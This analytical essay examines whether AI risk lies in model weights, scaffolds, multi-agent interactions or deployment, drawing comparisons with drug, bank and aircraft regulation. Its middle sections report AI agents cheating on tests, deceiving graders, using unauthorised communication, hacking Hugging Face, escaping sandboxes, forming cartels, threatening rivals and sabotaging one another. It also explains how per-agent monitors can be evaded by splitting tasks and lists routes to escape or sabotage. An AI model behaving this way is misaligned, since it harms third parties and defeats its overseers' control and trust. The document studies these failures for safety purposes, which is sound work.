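An *asset gain* comes from something the developer doesn't have, such as secret data on pathogens, undisclosed software flaws or military hardware. Goemans and colleagues cite a 2023 finding that specialised data can improve performance as much as using a thousand times more computation in training. They admit that outsiders can't easily measure the effect of secret assets, but few people hold such assets. For most who do, the relevant safeguard is whatever already controls access to them.

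They also expect changes that have only begun. A model that controls a robot can turn a false belief into an injury. A model that keeps learning while people use it could drift away from the version the developer tested. When many people use AI, problems can also arise that no model has on its own. If one model becomes dominant, a subtle flaw in it becomes widespread, which Goemans and colleagues call *monoculture*. If agents in financial markets respond to one another, a small failure can set off a series of larger ones.

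### Whether the base model sets the limit

Goemans and colleagues consider the objection that the model still determines what any scaffold or budget can achieve. Big Sleep and other famous systems used models at or near the frontier. If that is generally true, a developer that measures and controls the base model controls most of the danger.

The AISI researchers' results partly support this objection. With the same large budgets, newer models usually solved harder problems than older ones, and solved them more reliably. In a simulated attack on a company network, Claude Sonnet 4.5, the oldest model in that test, stopped making progress before it reached its limit of 100 million tokens. Inference gains also depend on training, because reinforcement learning made models good at using extra computation.

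Goemans and colleagues reply that even if the best model sets the upper limit, more people can reach dangerous abilities as weaker and cheaper models improve. They don't dispute that the base model matters. They say other measures should complement rather than replace work on models, and that extra work on models may bring diminishing returns.

A simple calculation shows why both sides can be right. Suppose a model has a probability p of succeeding at a hacking task on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. The chance of at least one success in k attempts is

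1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

A strong model with a 2% chance of success per attempt has about a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 attempts. A weak model with a 0.01% chance per attempt looks safe because its chance over 50 attempts is only about 0.5%, but it also reaches 64% after about 10,100 attempts. At a dollar per attempt, reaching 64% costs an attacker $50 with the strong model and about $10,000 with the weak one, a price that would stop a teenager but not a criminal gang.

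In this example, the base model determines how large a budget the attack needs, but it doesn't set a fixed limit on what an attacker can achieve. A model would be safe at any budget only if it had no chance of succeeding on any attempt, which may have been true of Sonnet 4.5 on the later stages of the simulated attack. Goemans and colleagues therefore want developers to ask what a person with given resources could get a model to do in a given time, rather than look for the most it could ever do.

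The calculation also assumes that the attacker can recognise a success. McFadyen and colleagues found that, on the test of expert knowledge, repeated answers added 25.2 points when the model received feedback on whether each one was right, and 9.3 points when it didn't. A hacker knows at once whether a break-in has worked, but someone trying to make a pathogen would have to test each idea in a laboratory, so ten thousand attempts would not be feasible.

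Goemans and colleagues discuss several ways to supplement assessments of models. The builder of an agent far more capable than its base model could run its own safety tests. Cloud companies could look for suspicious spikes in computation, if they can do so without reading private data. Researchers could test how agents behave together. Goemans and colleagues also mention rules for whole companies, and measures that would help against any attacker, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA. They acknowledge that many of these ideas are untested and some may prove impractical, but they think it would be riskier to start on them only after assessments of models had clearly failed.

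Staff at a leading developer argue in public that governing models is necessary but not enough. The paper gives their own views and isn't Google policy. Its conclusion could suit Google, because it would move some responsibility to the companies that build on Google's models. But Google also builds agents and sells cloud computing, so several of the proposals would create work for it. The paper is some evidence against any version of the risk explanation in which developers assess single models because they believe nearly all the danger is there, since at least some people at Google DeepMind don't believe that.

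### Faults between working parts

The gains that Goemans and colleagues describe make a model more capable. A product can also become more dangerous without becoming more capable, if its parts work badly together. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026) calls this a *cascade*.

One example is a company's mental health chatbot. An employee who is just having a bad afternoon writes that they feel overwhelmed. The chatbot looks up the employee's recent messages, which mention deadlines and late nights, and another company's software classifies the situation as a crisis based on them. The chatbot then passes a crisis plan to a language model, which writes a reply that would suit someone in a crisis. The employee now has a formal report on file.

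The language model's response was sensible given the plan it received, so a test of the model alone would find no fault. A test of the whole chatbot might show that it overreacts, but not whether the cause was the message search, the crisis detector or the way they fit together. Neumann and Singh want auditors to trace how each part changes the information it passes on.

They view cascades in two ways. In a *component cascade*, the effects of filters, instructions, memory and other parts add up or cancel out. In a *stakeholder cascade*, different organisations control those parts, so nobody sees the whole sequence. The chatbot could have the first problem even if one company had built all of it. Because the paper is conceptual and the chatbot is hypothetical, the paper shows how such failures could happen but not how often they do. Tracing failures would also be harder for agents like Birch's,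 which choose their tools and suppliers as they go.

Engineers of cars, aircraft and medical equipment have dealt with combined parts for much longer than AI developers have. In *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) compare the two groups' methods. They call the developers' approach *upstream* safety. It starts with a model's abilities and mostly leaves out where people will use it. In *downstream* safety, engineers start with a product in a particular place, identify what could hurt someone there, and work back to the faults that could cause it.

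The risks of a humanoid robot depend on where it works. In a care home, it will touch frail people who may move unpredictably, so the engineers limit its force. In a factory, the people most at risk are maintenance workers, who need a way to switch off its autonomy before they go near it. The robot is the same in both places, so a safety report that covered only the robot would miss who is at risk in each and what protection they need.

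A developer can't wait to find out where every customer will use its model. Car engineers have the same difficulty, and one of their standards lets them analyse a part without knowing its final use. McDermid and colleagues say this is hard in practice. One of them advised on an electric motor that a carmaker might fit to each wheel, only to the rear axle, or in some other arrangement. Analysing all the arrangements was more complicated than analysing one car. Alder's model has far more possible uses than a motor.

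The two approaches also differ in the failure rates they accept. Downstream engineers may aim for at most one dangerous failure per million hours, while attackers get past some models' safeguards in tens of percent of attempts. McDermid and colleagues point out that this comparison depends on context, because a failure that would be a disaster in one product may be harmless in another.

They would keep upstream testing, and suggest that developers describe the general ways their models fail so that product engineers can turn each one into a specific question. Alder might report that its model sometimes misreads unfamiliar formats. Birch could then ask what happens if a supplier's order form has no field for allergies. This would make good use of what each company knows, but it depends on Alder reporting its model's weaknesses in useful detail and on Birch having someone who can act on them.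 *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases (2025)* takes a similar whole-system approach to both specialised and general-purpose AI.

### Where the deciding fact is for four risks

The dangers differ too much for a single answer to whether risk is "in the model". It is more useful to take one risk at a time and ask which fact would change a verdict of "safe" to "unsafe". The answer depends on what else one assumes, so the table shows where that fact is most likely to be found for each risk.

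| Risk | Fact that would change the verdict | Where it is |
|---|---|---|
| Help with a biological weapon | Whether the model has practical knowledge that a novice lacks | Weights |
| Cyberattack | How much tools and extra attempts add to the model's skill | Scaffold |
| Price collusion between agents | How the other seller's agent responds | Interaction |
| One error repeated by many copies | How many people rely on the same model without an independent check | Deployment |

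Biological weapons best support the risk explanation. Filtering experiments suggest that developers can keep much of the relevant knowledge out of a model, and trial and error can't easily replace it. A company deciding whether to release a model without special safeguards has to know whether the model could give a novice serious help, and it can learn most of that by testing the weights. A few governments or laboratories with secret pathogen data are an exception. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that a model often can't distinguish a terrorist's question from a student's, but the company doesn't have to judge individual questions to make this decision.

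For cyberattacks, the weights still matter a great deal, since a weak enough model won't succeed in any scaffold. But for a model near the threshold, a better scaffold or a bigger budget could change the result without further training. The target's defences also matter. AISI's simulated networks had no defenders, so success there doesn't prove that a model could break into a well-guarded company. A developer that believed the risk explanation should therefore put a lot of effort into building scaffolds and paying for long tests. OpenAI's policy of using the best scaffolds available and treating the result as a lower bound fits that prediction.

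Price collusion is different because the same agent can be harmless with one competitor and harmful with another. Suppose Cedar and one rival sell identical gloves that cost them $4 a box. Hospitals need 1,000 boxes a week and buy from the cheaper seller, or half from each if the prices are equal. At $6, each seller makes a weekly profit of $1,000. If Cedar cuts its price to $5.50 and the rival is slow to respond, Cedar sells all 1,000 boxes and makes $1,500. If the rival's agent matches the cut at once, Cedar still sells only 500 boxes and its profit falls to $750. If Cedar instead raises its price to $7 and the rival follows, each makes $1,500.

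Each seller may have told its agent only to match the other's price and look for more profit. Cedar's agent would bring prices down against a rival that undercuts it, but would learn to push them up against another agent that matches every change, without any message or secret agreement. Goemans and colleagues, drawing on work by Hammond and colleagues, list collusion among the failures that nobody can assess by testing a model in isolation. That is true here, though Alder could learn something by testing its model against an imitation rival. A tendency to propose secret deals would be a property of the model's weights, but the gloves can become too expensive even if the model has no such tendency.

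A flaw in a model's weights can affect every copy, but its seriousness depends on how the model is deployed. Suppose 1,000 hospitals use AI to check drug doses, and each system has a 1% chance of misreading a new label. If the systems fail independently, about ten hospitals will get the dose wrong. If they all run the same model and share any flaw, there is a 99% chance that none will get it wrong and a 1% chance that all 1,000 will. The average is ten hospitals in both cases, and a test of the model would give the same 1% figure. But other hospitals can help with ten emergencies, and there may not be enough staff or antidote anywhere for a thousand.

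Downstream engineers normally guard against single faults by adding a second, different check. If each check misses 1 error in 100 and the two fail independently, the chance that both miss the same error is 1 in 10,000. If the second check is another copy of the same model, that chance may stay at 1 in 100, because both copies can miss the same errors. Engineers call this a *common mode failure*. Buying the second check from another developer should help, but McDermid and colleagues warn that two models trained on the same data will probably have similar weaknesses.

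## When one company runs many copies of its own model

Alder's research department is also prone to shared errors, because its thousand agents all run on one model. A mistake by one agent can also mislead the rest. Alder controls every agent, yet developers don't test groups like this one thoroughly, so being unable to see or control groups can't be the only reason they neglect them.

### Group tests in system cards

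In late August 2026, system cards contained almost no tests of agents interacting, according to *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (2026) by Will Anderson of the Cooperative AI Foundation. Anderson found some basic tests of what groups of agents can do in Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5. The only other example was Vending Bench Arena, a simulation in which agents run competing vending-machine businesses. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra came out eight days later and includes the test with instructions planted on a message board, but that test involved no other agent.

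Vending Bench Arena shows that even a simple group test can be useful. In the simulation, Claude lied, formed illegal cartels, threatened rivals and refused to pay refunds. Anthropic blamed this on training Claude to resist exploitation by hostile agents, along with some training on business tasks. The behaviour disappeared when Anthropic left both out of the training for Claude Opus 4.8. A test without competitors would probably have missed most of this, because forming a cartel requires other agents.

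A company may also run group tests without reporting them in a system card, as Anthropic did that summer. But a test that isn't reported in the card probably had little influence on the release.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could hack, including a research model it never intended to release. The test had 898 tasks, and each agent was supposed to work alone, without internet access, in a sandbox (an isolated virtual computer). OpenAI was assessing individual models, but it ran tens of thousands of copies in parallel on the same infrastructure.

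The agents found that they could leave one another messages in software they shared, and they turned it into a message board. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), carried out with a researcher from Redwood Research, found that roughly 1,200 agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files there between 8 and 13 July. They were mostly looking for ways to cheat on the test. About 700 joined an attack on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, which they thought might hold useful information. They obtained company credentials and some private data and code. The research model ran about 95% of the attacking agents, and GPT-5.6 Sol ran the rest.

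The group was fairly well organised. While it was active, one agent sent out about a tenth of all assignments, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work traceable to it. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments whose results would help the others. METR concluded that the agents reached milestones none could have reached alone.

The agents also passed on the mistaken belief that OpenAI would check how they had got their answers. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the correct answers, and they could have submitted them and passed. Instead, hundreds of them spent days trying to use deception to get past a check that OpenAI's scoring didn't include. METR thinks the attack on Hugging Face was mainly an attempt to learn how the scoring worked, while OpenAI puts more weight on the search for solutions.

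Agents with identical weights behaved differently after reading the board. One wrote in its reasoning that it shouldn't harm a real company, then went ahead with the attack after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Others called it unethical and left. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes some agents that took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data. Anderson, writing the same day, knew of no agents that had tried to stop or report the group.

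### What OpenAI was monitoring

Before the incident, OpenAI had automated monitors that checked its agents' written reasoning for misbehaviour. They covered many of its main reinforcement learning runs and most of its staff's use of coding agents, but not these hacking tests. OpenAI's technical report on the incident explains that the company had concentrated on coding rather than research workloads. That priority was defensible, since coding agents work on the company's real software while the test agents were supposed to be sealed off.

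OpenAI had also switched off the filters that normally block hacking, because it wanted to measure the models' full ability. OpenAI describes only the filters as deliberately off, although Anderson writes that it intentionally disabled its monitoring. The failure to extend the monitoring to a new place may not have been deliberate.

OpenAI had several warnings. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board and noticed forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a security alert led responders to agents using a board during a hacking test, but the on-call staff advised them that they didn't need to stop the run. A week later, the agents generated so much traffic that the shared software failed. OpenAI rebuilt it, which happened to erase the board, and resumed the tests on 7 July. The next day, agents were exchanging messages again. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that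 someone had broken in, and OpenAI worked out on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible.

OpenAI could have read every transcript and stopped every run, so lack of control over the agents doesn't explain why it missed this. Measures other than a group test might also have helped. OpenAI calculates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. As far as Anderson knows, all such monitoring checks each agent's work separately. OpenAI also found that a model could be more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure in the same test when run with the instructions and software that customers get.

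However, monitoring each agent separately can fail when an attacker divides a harmful job into parts that look harmless, as in research by Makins and colleagues that Anderson cites. The state-backed group that used Claude Code for espionage in 2025 got round Anthropic's safeguards in much the same way. OpenAI's agents were easier to catch because many of them wrote openly about what they were doing.

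### What remains uncertain about the causes

OpenAI identifies four patterns that contributed to the incident: cheating to get a higher score, persistence on tasks that seemed impossible, unauthorised communication, and agents adopting one another's goals. The evidence about impossible tasks is strong. Of the 898 tasks, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Agents with larger reasoning budgets were also more likely to take part.

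The origin of the communication is less clear. OpenAI trains its leading models to split a job among a few subagents, which exchange information through an official tool. It believes some agents carried this habit over to settings without the tool. A review of one training run partly supports this, because the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication rose sharply during training. But METR could not confirm the explanation because its agreement with OpenAI excluded how the behaviour arose in training.

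It is also unclear how much the group changed its members. The board may have made well-behaved agents worse, or it may mainly have given agents that were already looking for a way to cheat an excuse to go further. Anderson points out that other agents were unlikely to find the board, which supports the second explanation. OpenAI could investigate this with a group test, running the same tasks with and without a board in a properly sealed environment.

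METR's findings also have a limitation. The transcripts were too long for three people to read in six days, so METR used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse most of them, using about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI. Some of the attacking agents had run on the same model. METR found that the model's analysis often favoured the agent whose transcript it was reading. It didn't catch the model lying, but could not rule out deliberate deception.

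### Whether one agent's results predict a group's

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems*, published in August 2026, reports controlled experiments on groups of the company's own models. In the most reassuring experiment, 45 agents looked for security flaws in 15 open-source software projects. They had identical instructions and a shared forum, and they reviewed one another's findings. A separate agent decided whether each flaw was real and new. For comparison, Anthropic also had independent agents search assigned parts of the same projects.

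With Claude Mythos Preview, the group found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, or about 102,000 per flaw. The independent agents found 21 using 6.5 million, or about 310,000 per flaw. But roughly half of the flaws the group found were in code that the independent agents hadn't been told to search. Anthropic judged that the two methods used about the same number of tokens per flaw within the same code.

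A developer that had tested only independent agents would therefore have had a fair idea of what each flaw cost to find, but would have been wrong about which flaws a group would find, since the group found only 12 of the 21 that the independent agents found. Anderson also warns that this kind of search is easy to divide up, and that a real attack may benefit more from coordination because the attackers have to act before the defenders respond.

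The results were much worse when agents got in one another's way. Anthropic told three copies of a model to translate the same program, each into a different programming language, without mentioning the other copies. It ran this test 120 times with each model, for four hours at a time. Every model it tested soon treated the other copies as saboteurs and sabotaged them in return. Agents disabled one another's accounts and wrote malicious programs that copied themselves. A test of any one agent alone would have shown it doing a routine job.

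Newer models reached a truce more often. Claude Mythos 5 ended 98% of its runs in one, while most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. But the Mythos models often locked the other agents out before making a truce with them. If Alder recorded only how each run ended, it would give Mythos 5 an excellent score and miss the damage done before the truce.

A third experiment compared groups with single agents. Groups of four agents chose between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts they all had favoured the worse option, but individual agents also had facts that should have changed the decision. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly nearly every time. Groups running on Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups running on the other models did so only 17% to 36% of the time, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

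This failure could easily occur in Alder's research department. Suppose four copies are deciding whether a new safety filter works. All four have seen the same encouraging results, and one has also noticed that the test data were corrupted. If that copy doesn't mention the problem, or the others outvote it, the department adopts a filter that doesn't work. An assessment of the model would show that it can interpret the evidence well when given all of it.

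Copies of one model also tend to make the same choice at the same time. When Anthropic asked agents to submit jobs to a system with limited capacity, they flooded it with up to 30 automatic requests a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs. A single agent doing this would be a nuisance, but a group of them made the system nearly useless. In a pricing game with three to eight sellers, agents with a private channel agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When Anthropic removed the channel, they used a public list to match prices to the penny, much like the two glove sellers.

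Anthropic expects agents in the real world to behave less uniformly, because they will have different histories and won't all be Claude models. Alder can't rely on those differences inside its own research department, where every agent runs on the same weights and many see the same files. The experiments were artificial, so they can't show how often such failures happen in normal use. But they show that results from testing a model alone can predict a group's behavior well on one task and very poorly on another.

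### Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report

Anthropic also published a company-wide Risk Report that August, covering Mythos 5 and a slightly more capable internal model called Model 2. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic, citing recent cybersecurity incidents, raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low".

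Anthropic's claims still imply a "very low" risk. The company chose the new rating of "low" more because it had become less certain of those claims than because of any new measurement. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz goes through the argument claim by claim and agrees with the rating, but finds several of the claims weak.

The method doesn't suit groups very well. Anthropic defines misalignment as a property of "a specific computation performed by a model in a given context", and total risk as the expected harm from all such computations added together. This could include a group's misconduct if some of its members behaved badly, but it would leave out harm that arises when every agent behaves reasonably, as in the case of the warehouse full of gloves. The report covers only catastrophic harm, so it would exclude the gloves in any case, but its definition of risk would also exclude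 a much larger failure of the same kind.

*Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a blog post about the report, lists the eight routes to catastrophe that Anthropic considers. They include sabotage of safety research, escape from the company's computers, and interference in governments or other AI developers. Two involve a model helping future models by hiding something in code or training data. None is specifically about agents leading one another to misbehave, although a group of agents could take any of the eight.

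Part of the argument also depends on how the agents' actions are related. Anthropic reasons that a misaligned model would probably have to try many times before it did serious harm, that many of those attempts would happen where the company was monitoring, and that it would catch at least one and respond. Suppose each attempt has a 10% chance of being in a monitored place, where the monitor always catches it. If 50 attempts are independent, the chance of catching at least one is

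1 − 0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 99.5%.

If all 50 copies work in the same place and the company has a 10% chance of monitoring it, the chance of catching any of them is only 10%. OpenAI's agents were closer to the second case, because they were all working on tests that the reasoning monitors didn't cover. OpenAI's experience also casts doubt on the last step of the argument, because the company noticed some of the activity in May and June but didn't stop it.

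Anderson finds the report's view of present risk broadly reasonable but thinks it underestimates failures that affect many copies at once. Anthropic might answer that it monitors more widely than OpenAI did. But when Anthropic discovered that July that its models had broken into outside systems during tests, it had looked only because of OpenAI's disclosure.

### Why developers hadn't tested groups

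A developer might have skipped testing groups of agents because it believed that tests of single models were enough. If so, it should be able to justify that belief, but OpenAI's account of the incident cites no earlier study showing that large groups of its agents were safe. Anthropic's researchers now reject the belief, writing that good coordination doesn't follow from intelligence or from the alignment of individual agents.

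The belief is more reasonable if it concerns only what a model is willing to do. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a model that the company deliberately trained on 80 tasks that rewarded cheating. In simulations based partly on the Hugging Face incident, the model broke out of its sandbox and attacked simulated companies. Anthropic's ordinary models didn't go nearly as far in the same simulations. So testing a single copy may show a developer whether the model would join an attack, but not how much 700 copies could achieve together.

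The novelty of multi-agent systems explains developers' focus on single models better in 2024 than in 2026. Anthropic says that true multi-agent systems are still in their infancy, and the Hugging Face attack was the first known case of its kind. But Hammond and colleagues had warned in 2025 that groups of agents could develop dangerous abilities or goals that no member had. The companion report to Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (July 2026) includes "Multi-Agent Stability" among its ten principles for managing the risks of agents. OpenAI was already training its models to work in groups, so it had its own reason to consider how they might misuse that skill.

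Groups are also hard to measure, partly because their behaviour can change with the number of agents. When Anthropic had groups build a computer game, agents running on Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 got far less of their work accepted into the shared code in groups of 80 than in groups of 10. The spread of ideas is also hard to simulate realistically. Anderson mentions a study that found it easy to prevent misaligned ideas from spreading between agents, but suspects that its simulated ideas may have been less catchy than real ones.

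These difficulties would justify imprecise results, but they don't explain why there were almost no results. Alder can test copies of its own model without facing the huge number of combinations that competitors' models would add. Anthropic repeated one experiment 120 times per model and another 400 times. OpenAI promised new multi-agent evaluations within six weeks of discovering its agents' role, so it evidently thought it could build them.

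Launch deadlines explain even less in this case. The model behind most of the attack had no launch date, because OpenAI never planned to release it. Anthropic also froze changes to its training tasks for about a month that spring, and both companies paused some testing and training after the summer's incidents. OpenAI used its pause to strengthen monitoring, alignment and containment. Anthropic introduced a real-time monitor that blocks attempts to escape, moved its riskiest tests to stronger sandboxes and asked outside testers to check that every task can be solved. None of the changes Anthropic listed was a group test, though its researchers had published their experiments less than three weeks earlier.

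Anthropic had some justification for this. Three of its four incidents happened because an outside tester had mistakenly left the internet connected, which a test of cooperating agents wouldn't have fixed. In the fourth, at the UK's AI Security Institute, copies of Mythos 5 did coordinate across separate test runs. A company whose models have just broken into other people's computers should probably secure its own systems first. Still, more time is evidently not enough to get a developer to test groups of agents.

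OpenAI's changes went further in this direction. It is building training tasks that teach models to distrust instructions from unauthorised agents, and expanding its evaluations of how agents interact. Its new incident-reporting rules specifically mention unauthorised coordination between agents. Either explanation would predict this response.

The earlier warnings are more revealing because nobody outside OpenAI knew about them. If the company had been acting mainly on its own judgment of the risk, the message boards of May and June should have prompted at least some testing of groups. Its actual response is roughly what we would expect if it was waiting for outsiders to object. California's questions about internal use were evidently not enough to change its approach.

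Both of these readings assume that the people in charge understood what their staff had seen, but OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July outage didn't know about the message board or realise how significant the communication between agents was. Teams at OpenAI seem to have kept to their own parts of the work, a habit Widder and Nafus described. Alignment researchers study how models behave, while security staff look for intruders, and dealing with a group of agents misusing shared software wasn't clearly part of either job.

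This kind of habit also fits what happened at Anthropic. Both Anthropic and OpenAI were monitoring their coding agents but had largely overlooked their tests, even though a hacking test gives a model a reason to break in and fewer safeguards against it. Each company then extended its existing monitors to cover the tests. OpenAI's new procedure will also specify which teams must respond when agents misbehave, who can stop a run, and who can approve restarting it.

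## How regulators of drugs, banks and aircraft deal with interactions

Nobody at OpenAI was clearly responsible for dealing with groups of agents until some agents broke into another company. Older industries have had a similar problem with harm that no single company is clearly responsible for. A drug company is responsible for its own drug, a bank for its own debts and an aircraft maker for its own aircraft, but regulators in all three industries also assess how several companies' products or decisions interact. Holding each company responsible for its own product therefore doesn't prevent safety assessments from covering interactions.

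| | Medicines | Banks | Aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is accountable | The company that applies for approval | Each bank | The manufacturer for the design, the airline for the flight |
| What regulators approve or supervise | One drug | One bank | One aircraft type |
| How anyone assesses interactions | The company tests its drug with a few standard drugs | The regulator combines many firms' responses to one crisis | Equipment follows a common standard, which authorities evaluate in use |
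| Who bears the cost | The company | The firms and the regulator | Airlines for the equipment, governments for much of the evaluation |
| What prompted the rules | Harm from drug combinations | The 2008 crisis and later market shocks | Mid-air collisions |

### How a few drugs stand in for the whole market

In 1990, doctors described a 39-year-old woman who had been feeling faint. She had been taking the allergy drug terfenadine for about a week when she started ketoconazole for a yeast infection. *Preventable Adverse Drug Reactions*, a teaching module that the Center for Education and Research on Therapeutics produced with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), reports that she developed a potentially fatal heart rhythm, which stopped after she came off the drugs.

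Terfenadine was normally harmless on its own. *Beyond Body Weight*, a 2026 review of drug development, explains that an enzyme called CYP3A4 breaks most of it down before it can affect the heart. Ketoconazole blocks that enzyme, so terfenadine builds up to a dangerous level. A test of either drug alone would probably have missed this interaction.

Regulators' requirements became stricter as scientists learned more about these enzymes, according to *Understanding and preventing drug–drug and drug–gene interactions* (Tannenbaum and Sheehan, 2014). The European Medicines Agency's *ICH M12 Guideline on drug interaction studies* (2024) contains the current international recommendations. Nine regulatory agencies and six industry organisations helped develop them, according to *ICH M12 Drug Interaction Studies Final Guidance* (Heymann, 2024), an FDA presentation. Regulators still approve one drug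 at a time, but they expect the applicant to find out how its drug and other companies' drugs affect each other.

The company first identifies, in the laboratory, the enzymes that break down its drug and checks whether the drug blocks any of seven common ones. If one enzyme accounts for at least a quarter of the drug's elimination from the body, the company generally has to study that route in people. It uses an *index drug*, one whose behaviour with a particular enzyme is already well understood.

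Suppose CYP3A, the group of enzymes that includes CYP3A4, breaks down a new heart drug. Volunteers take the drug with and without itraconazole, an antifungal that strongly inhibits CYP3A. If itraconazole makes no meaningful difference to the amount of heart drug in their blood, the company can generally assume that no other CYP3A inhibitor will. Volunteers also take midazolam, a sedative that CYP3A breaks down, with and without the heart drug. If the heart drug raises their exposure to midazolam at least fivefold, it counts as a strong CYP3A inhibitor, and doctors have reason to be careful about combining it with any drug that CYP3A breaks down.

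Index drugs can stand in for other drugs because they usually show the largest effect that an interaction through a given enzyme can have. If there were 1,000 other drugs on the market, testing a new one with each would take 1,000 studies. Testing seven enzymes in both directions, with one index drug per study, would take 14, and laboratory results could make some of those unnecessary. The company also doesn't need its competitors' cooperation, because it can buy the index drugs.

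Alder's ten stand-in agents would serve the same purpose as itraconazole, but biologists know why itraconazole can represent other drugs. Nobody has a comparable short list of the mechanisms by which AI agents affect one another. If Alder's model responds sensibly to a stand-in supplier that lies about shortages, that is weak evidence of how it would respond to Cedar's agent, which reports a shortage whenever orders jump.

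Drug companies have a milder version of this difficulty with transporters, the proteins that carry drugs into and out of cells. There are no index drugs for transporters, because drugs that act on one tend to act on others or on enzymes too. Companies instead test the new drug with drugs that patients are likely to take alongside it, and they can't extrapolate as far from the results. An AI developer could likewise start with the agents that its customers' agents meet most often.

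The guideline has gaps even for drugs. Most interaction studies cover two drugs, although many patients take more. The guideline also excludes combined effects on the body when neither drug changes the other's level, as when two drugs both slow the heart.

Knowing about an interaction doesn't always prevent it. When Roche's heart drug Posicor went on sale in August 1997, its label stated that it blocked certain liver enzymes and named three drugs that patients shouldn't take with it. The FDA added two more in December, after several patients had serious reactions (FDA, 1998). By June 1998 the number of potentially dangerous combinations had passed 25, too many to manage through a label, and Roche withdrew the drug. An FDA official later said that the reactions with one of these drugs "perhaps could have been anticipated", according to the Los Angeles Times' *POSICOR*. The agency had hoped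 that doctors would follow the label more closely.

The Posicor case suggests that publishing more about how models interact may not be enough to prevent harm. Alder could report that its model overreacts to news of shortages, but Birch would still have to read the report and change its agent's instructions. Drug interactions still do harm despite all the studies. *Drug–drug interactions* (Alahmari, Fatani and Ahmed, 2025) counted 167,065 reports of them to the FDA before April 2024, including 14,723 in which a patient died. These reports don't prove that the interactions caused the deaths, and they can't show how many people the studies have saved.

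The drug rules still count against one version of the accountability explanation. A regulator can require a company that is responsible for a single product to investigate products it doesn't control as a condition of approval. AI liability rules give companies a much vaguer reason to investigate other products, because a company has to guess which combinations a court will later ask about.

### How ten sound banks can fail together

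Banks can harm one another without any direct dealings, because one bank's asset sales lower the value of what the others own. After the 2008 crisis, Brunnermeier, Crockett and colleagues argued in *The fundamental principles of financial regulation* (2009) that regulators had been wrong to assume the financial system would be safe if each bank was. Their reason was that the steps a bank takes to protect itself in a crisis can make the whole system less stable.

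Suppose ten banks each own $60 billion of loans and $40 billion of the same bond, and each owes $94 billion. Each has $6 billion of *capital*, which is its assets minus its debts. A supervisor tests each bank by asking what would happen if the bond lost 5% of its value. Each would lose $2 billion and still have $4 billion of capital, so all ten pass.

But each bank also has a cautious internal rule that tells it to sell half its bonds after a fall of this size. Each bank's holding is now worth $38 billion. Suppose every sale by one bank takes another 1.5% off that value, or $0.57 billion, for all ten banks. If n banks sell, each bank's capital in billions of dollars is

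4 − 0.57n.

If one bank sold, each bank would be left with $3.43 billion. If seven sold, each would be left with only $10 million, and an eighth sale would bankrupt all ten. (For simplicity, the calculation assumes that the banks get the final, lowest price for what they sell.) Each bank's test correctly measured the effect of a fall in the price, but the supervisor had not asked about the further falls that the banks' own reactions would cause.

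According to The Leap Blog's *A blueprint for overcoming systemic risk* (2015), regulation pushed banks towards the same risk models and data, so they bought the same assets and then had to sell them at the same time. Copies of one AI model can fail together for much the same reason.

One remedy still regulates each bank individually but accounts for its effect on others. Since the crisis, international rules have required the banks whose failure would do the most damage to hold extra capital. The amount depends partly on a bank's size and how closely it is connected to other firms. If each bank in the example had started with another $2 billion of capital, all ten could have sold and each would still have had $0.3 billion left.

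A regulator can also test firms together. The Bank of England (2024) did this in its system-wide exploratory scenario, which it describes as the world's first exercise of its kind. About 50 firms took part, including banks, insurers, pension schemes and hedge funds, according to Financial Institutions News' *BoE publishes system-wide stress test results* (2024). The scenario drew on the Covid-19 shock and the 2022 crisis in British government bonds, as Central Banking's *Bank of England launches system-wide stress-test scenario* reported.

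The Bank of England's *System-wide exploratory scenario* describes the exercise's two rounds. In the first, each firm reported how the shock would affect it and what it would do in response. The Bank studied how these actions would affect one another, then ran a second round that took the interactions into account. If the ten banks above had taken part, the first round would have shown that all ten planned to sell the same bond. In the second, the Bank of England could have asked each of them what it would do at the price those sales would produce.

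The Bank of England found that firms' "collective actions amplify the initial shock", as quoted in BNN Bloomberg's *Non-Banks Are Underprepared for Times of Crisis, BOE Warns* (2024). Many firms would try to sell corporate bonds so quickly that the market could suddenly become illiquid. Insurance Journal (2024) also reported that some hedge funds and other non-bank firms would be unable to get the funding they needed. No firm could have discovered this by testing its own accounts, because the result depended on what the others planned to do.

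A similar exercise for AI could begin with a sudden shortage of hospital gloves. Birch, Cedar and their competitors would each run their agents in the scenario and send the results to a regulator, which would use them to write the next round. The companies wouldn't have to show one another their instructions or prices, which would avoid some of the problems with trade secrets and competition law. Each company would need to run its agent rather than predict the agent's behavior, since it may understand the agent less well than a bank understands its own trading rules.

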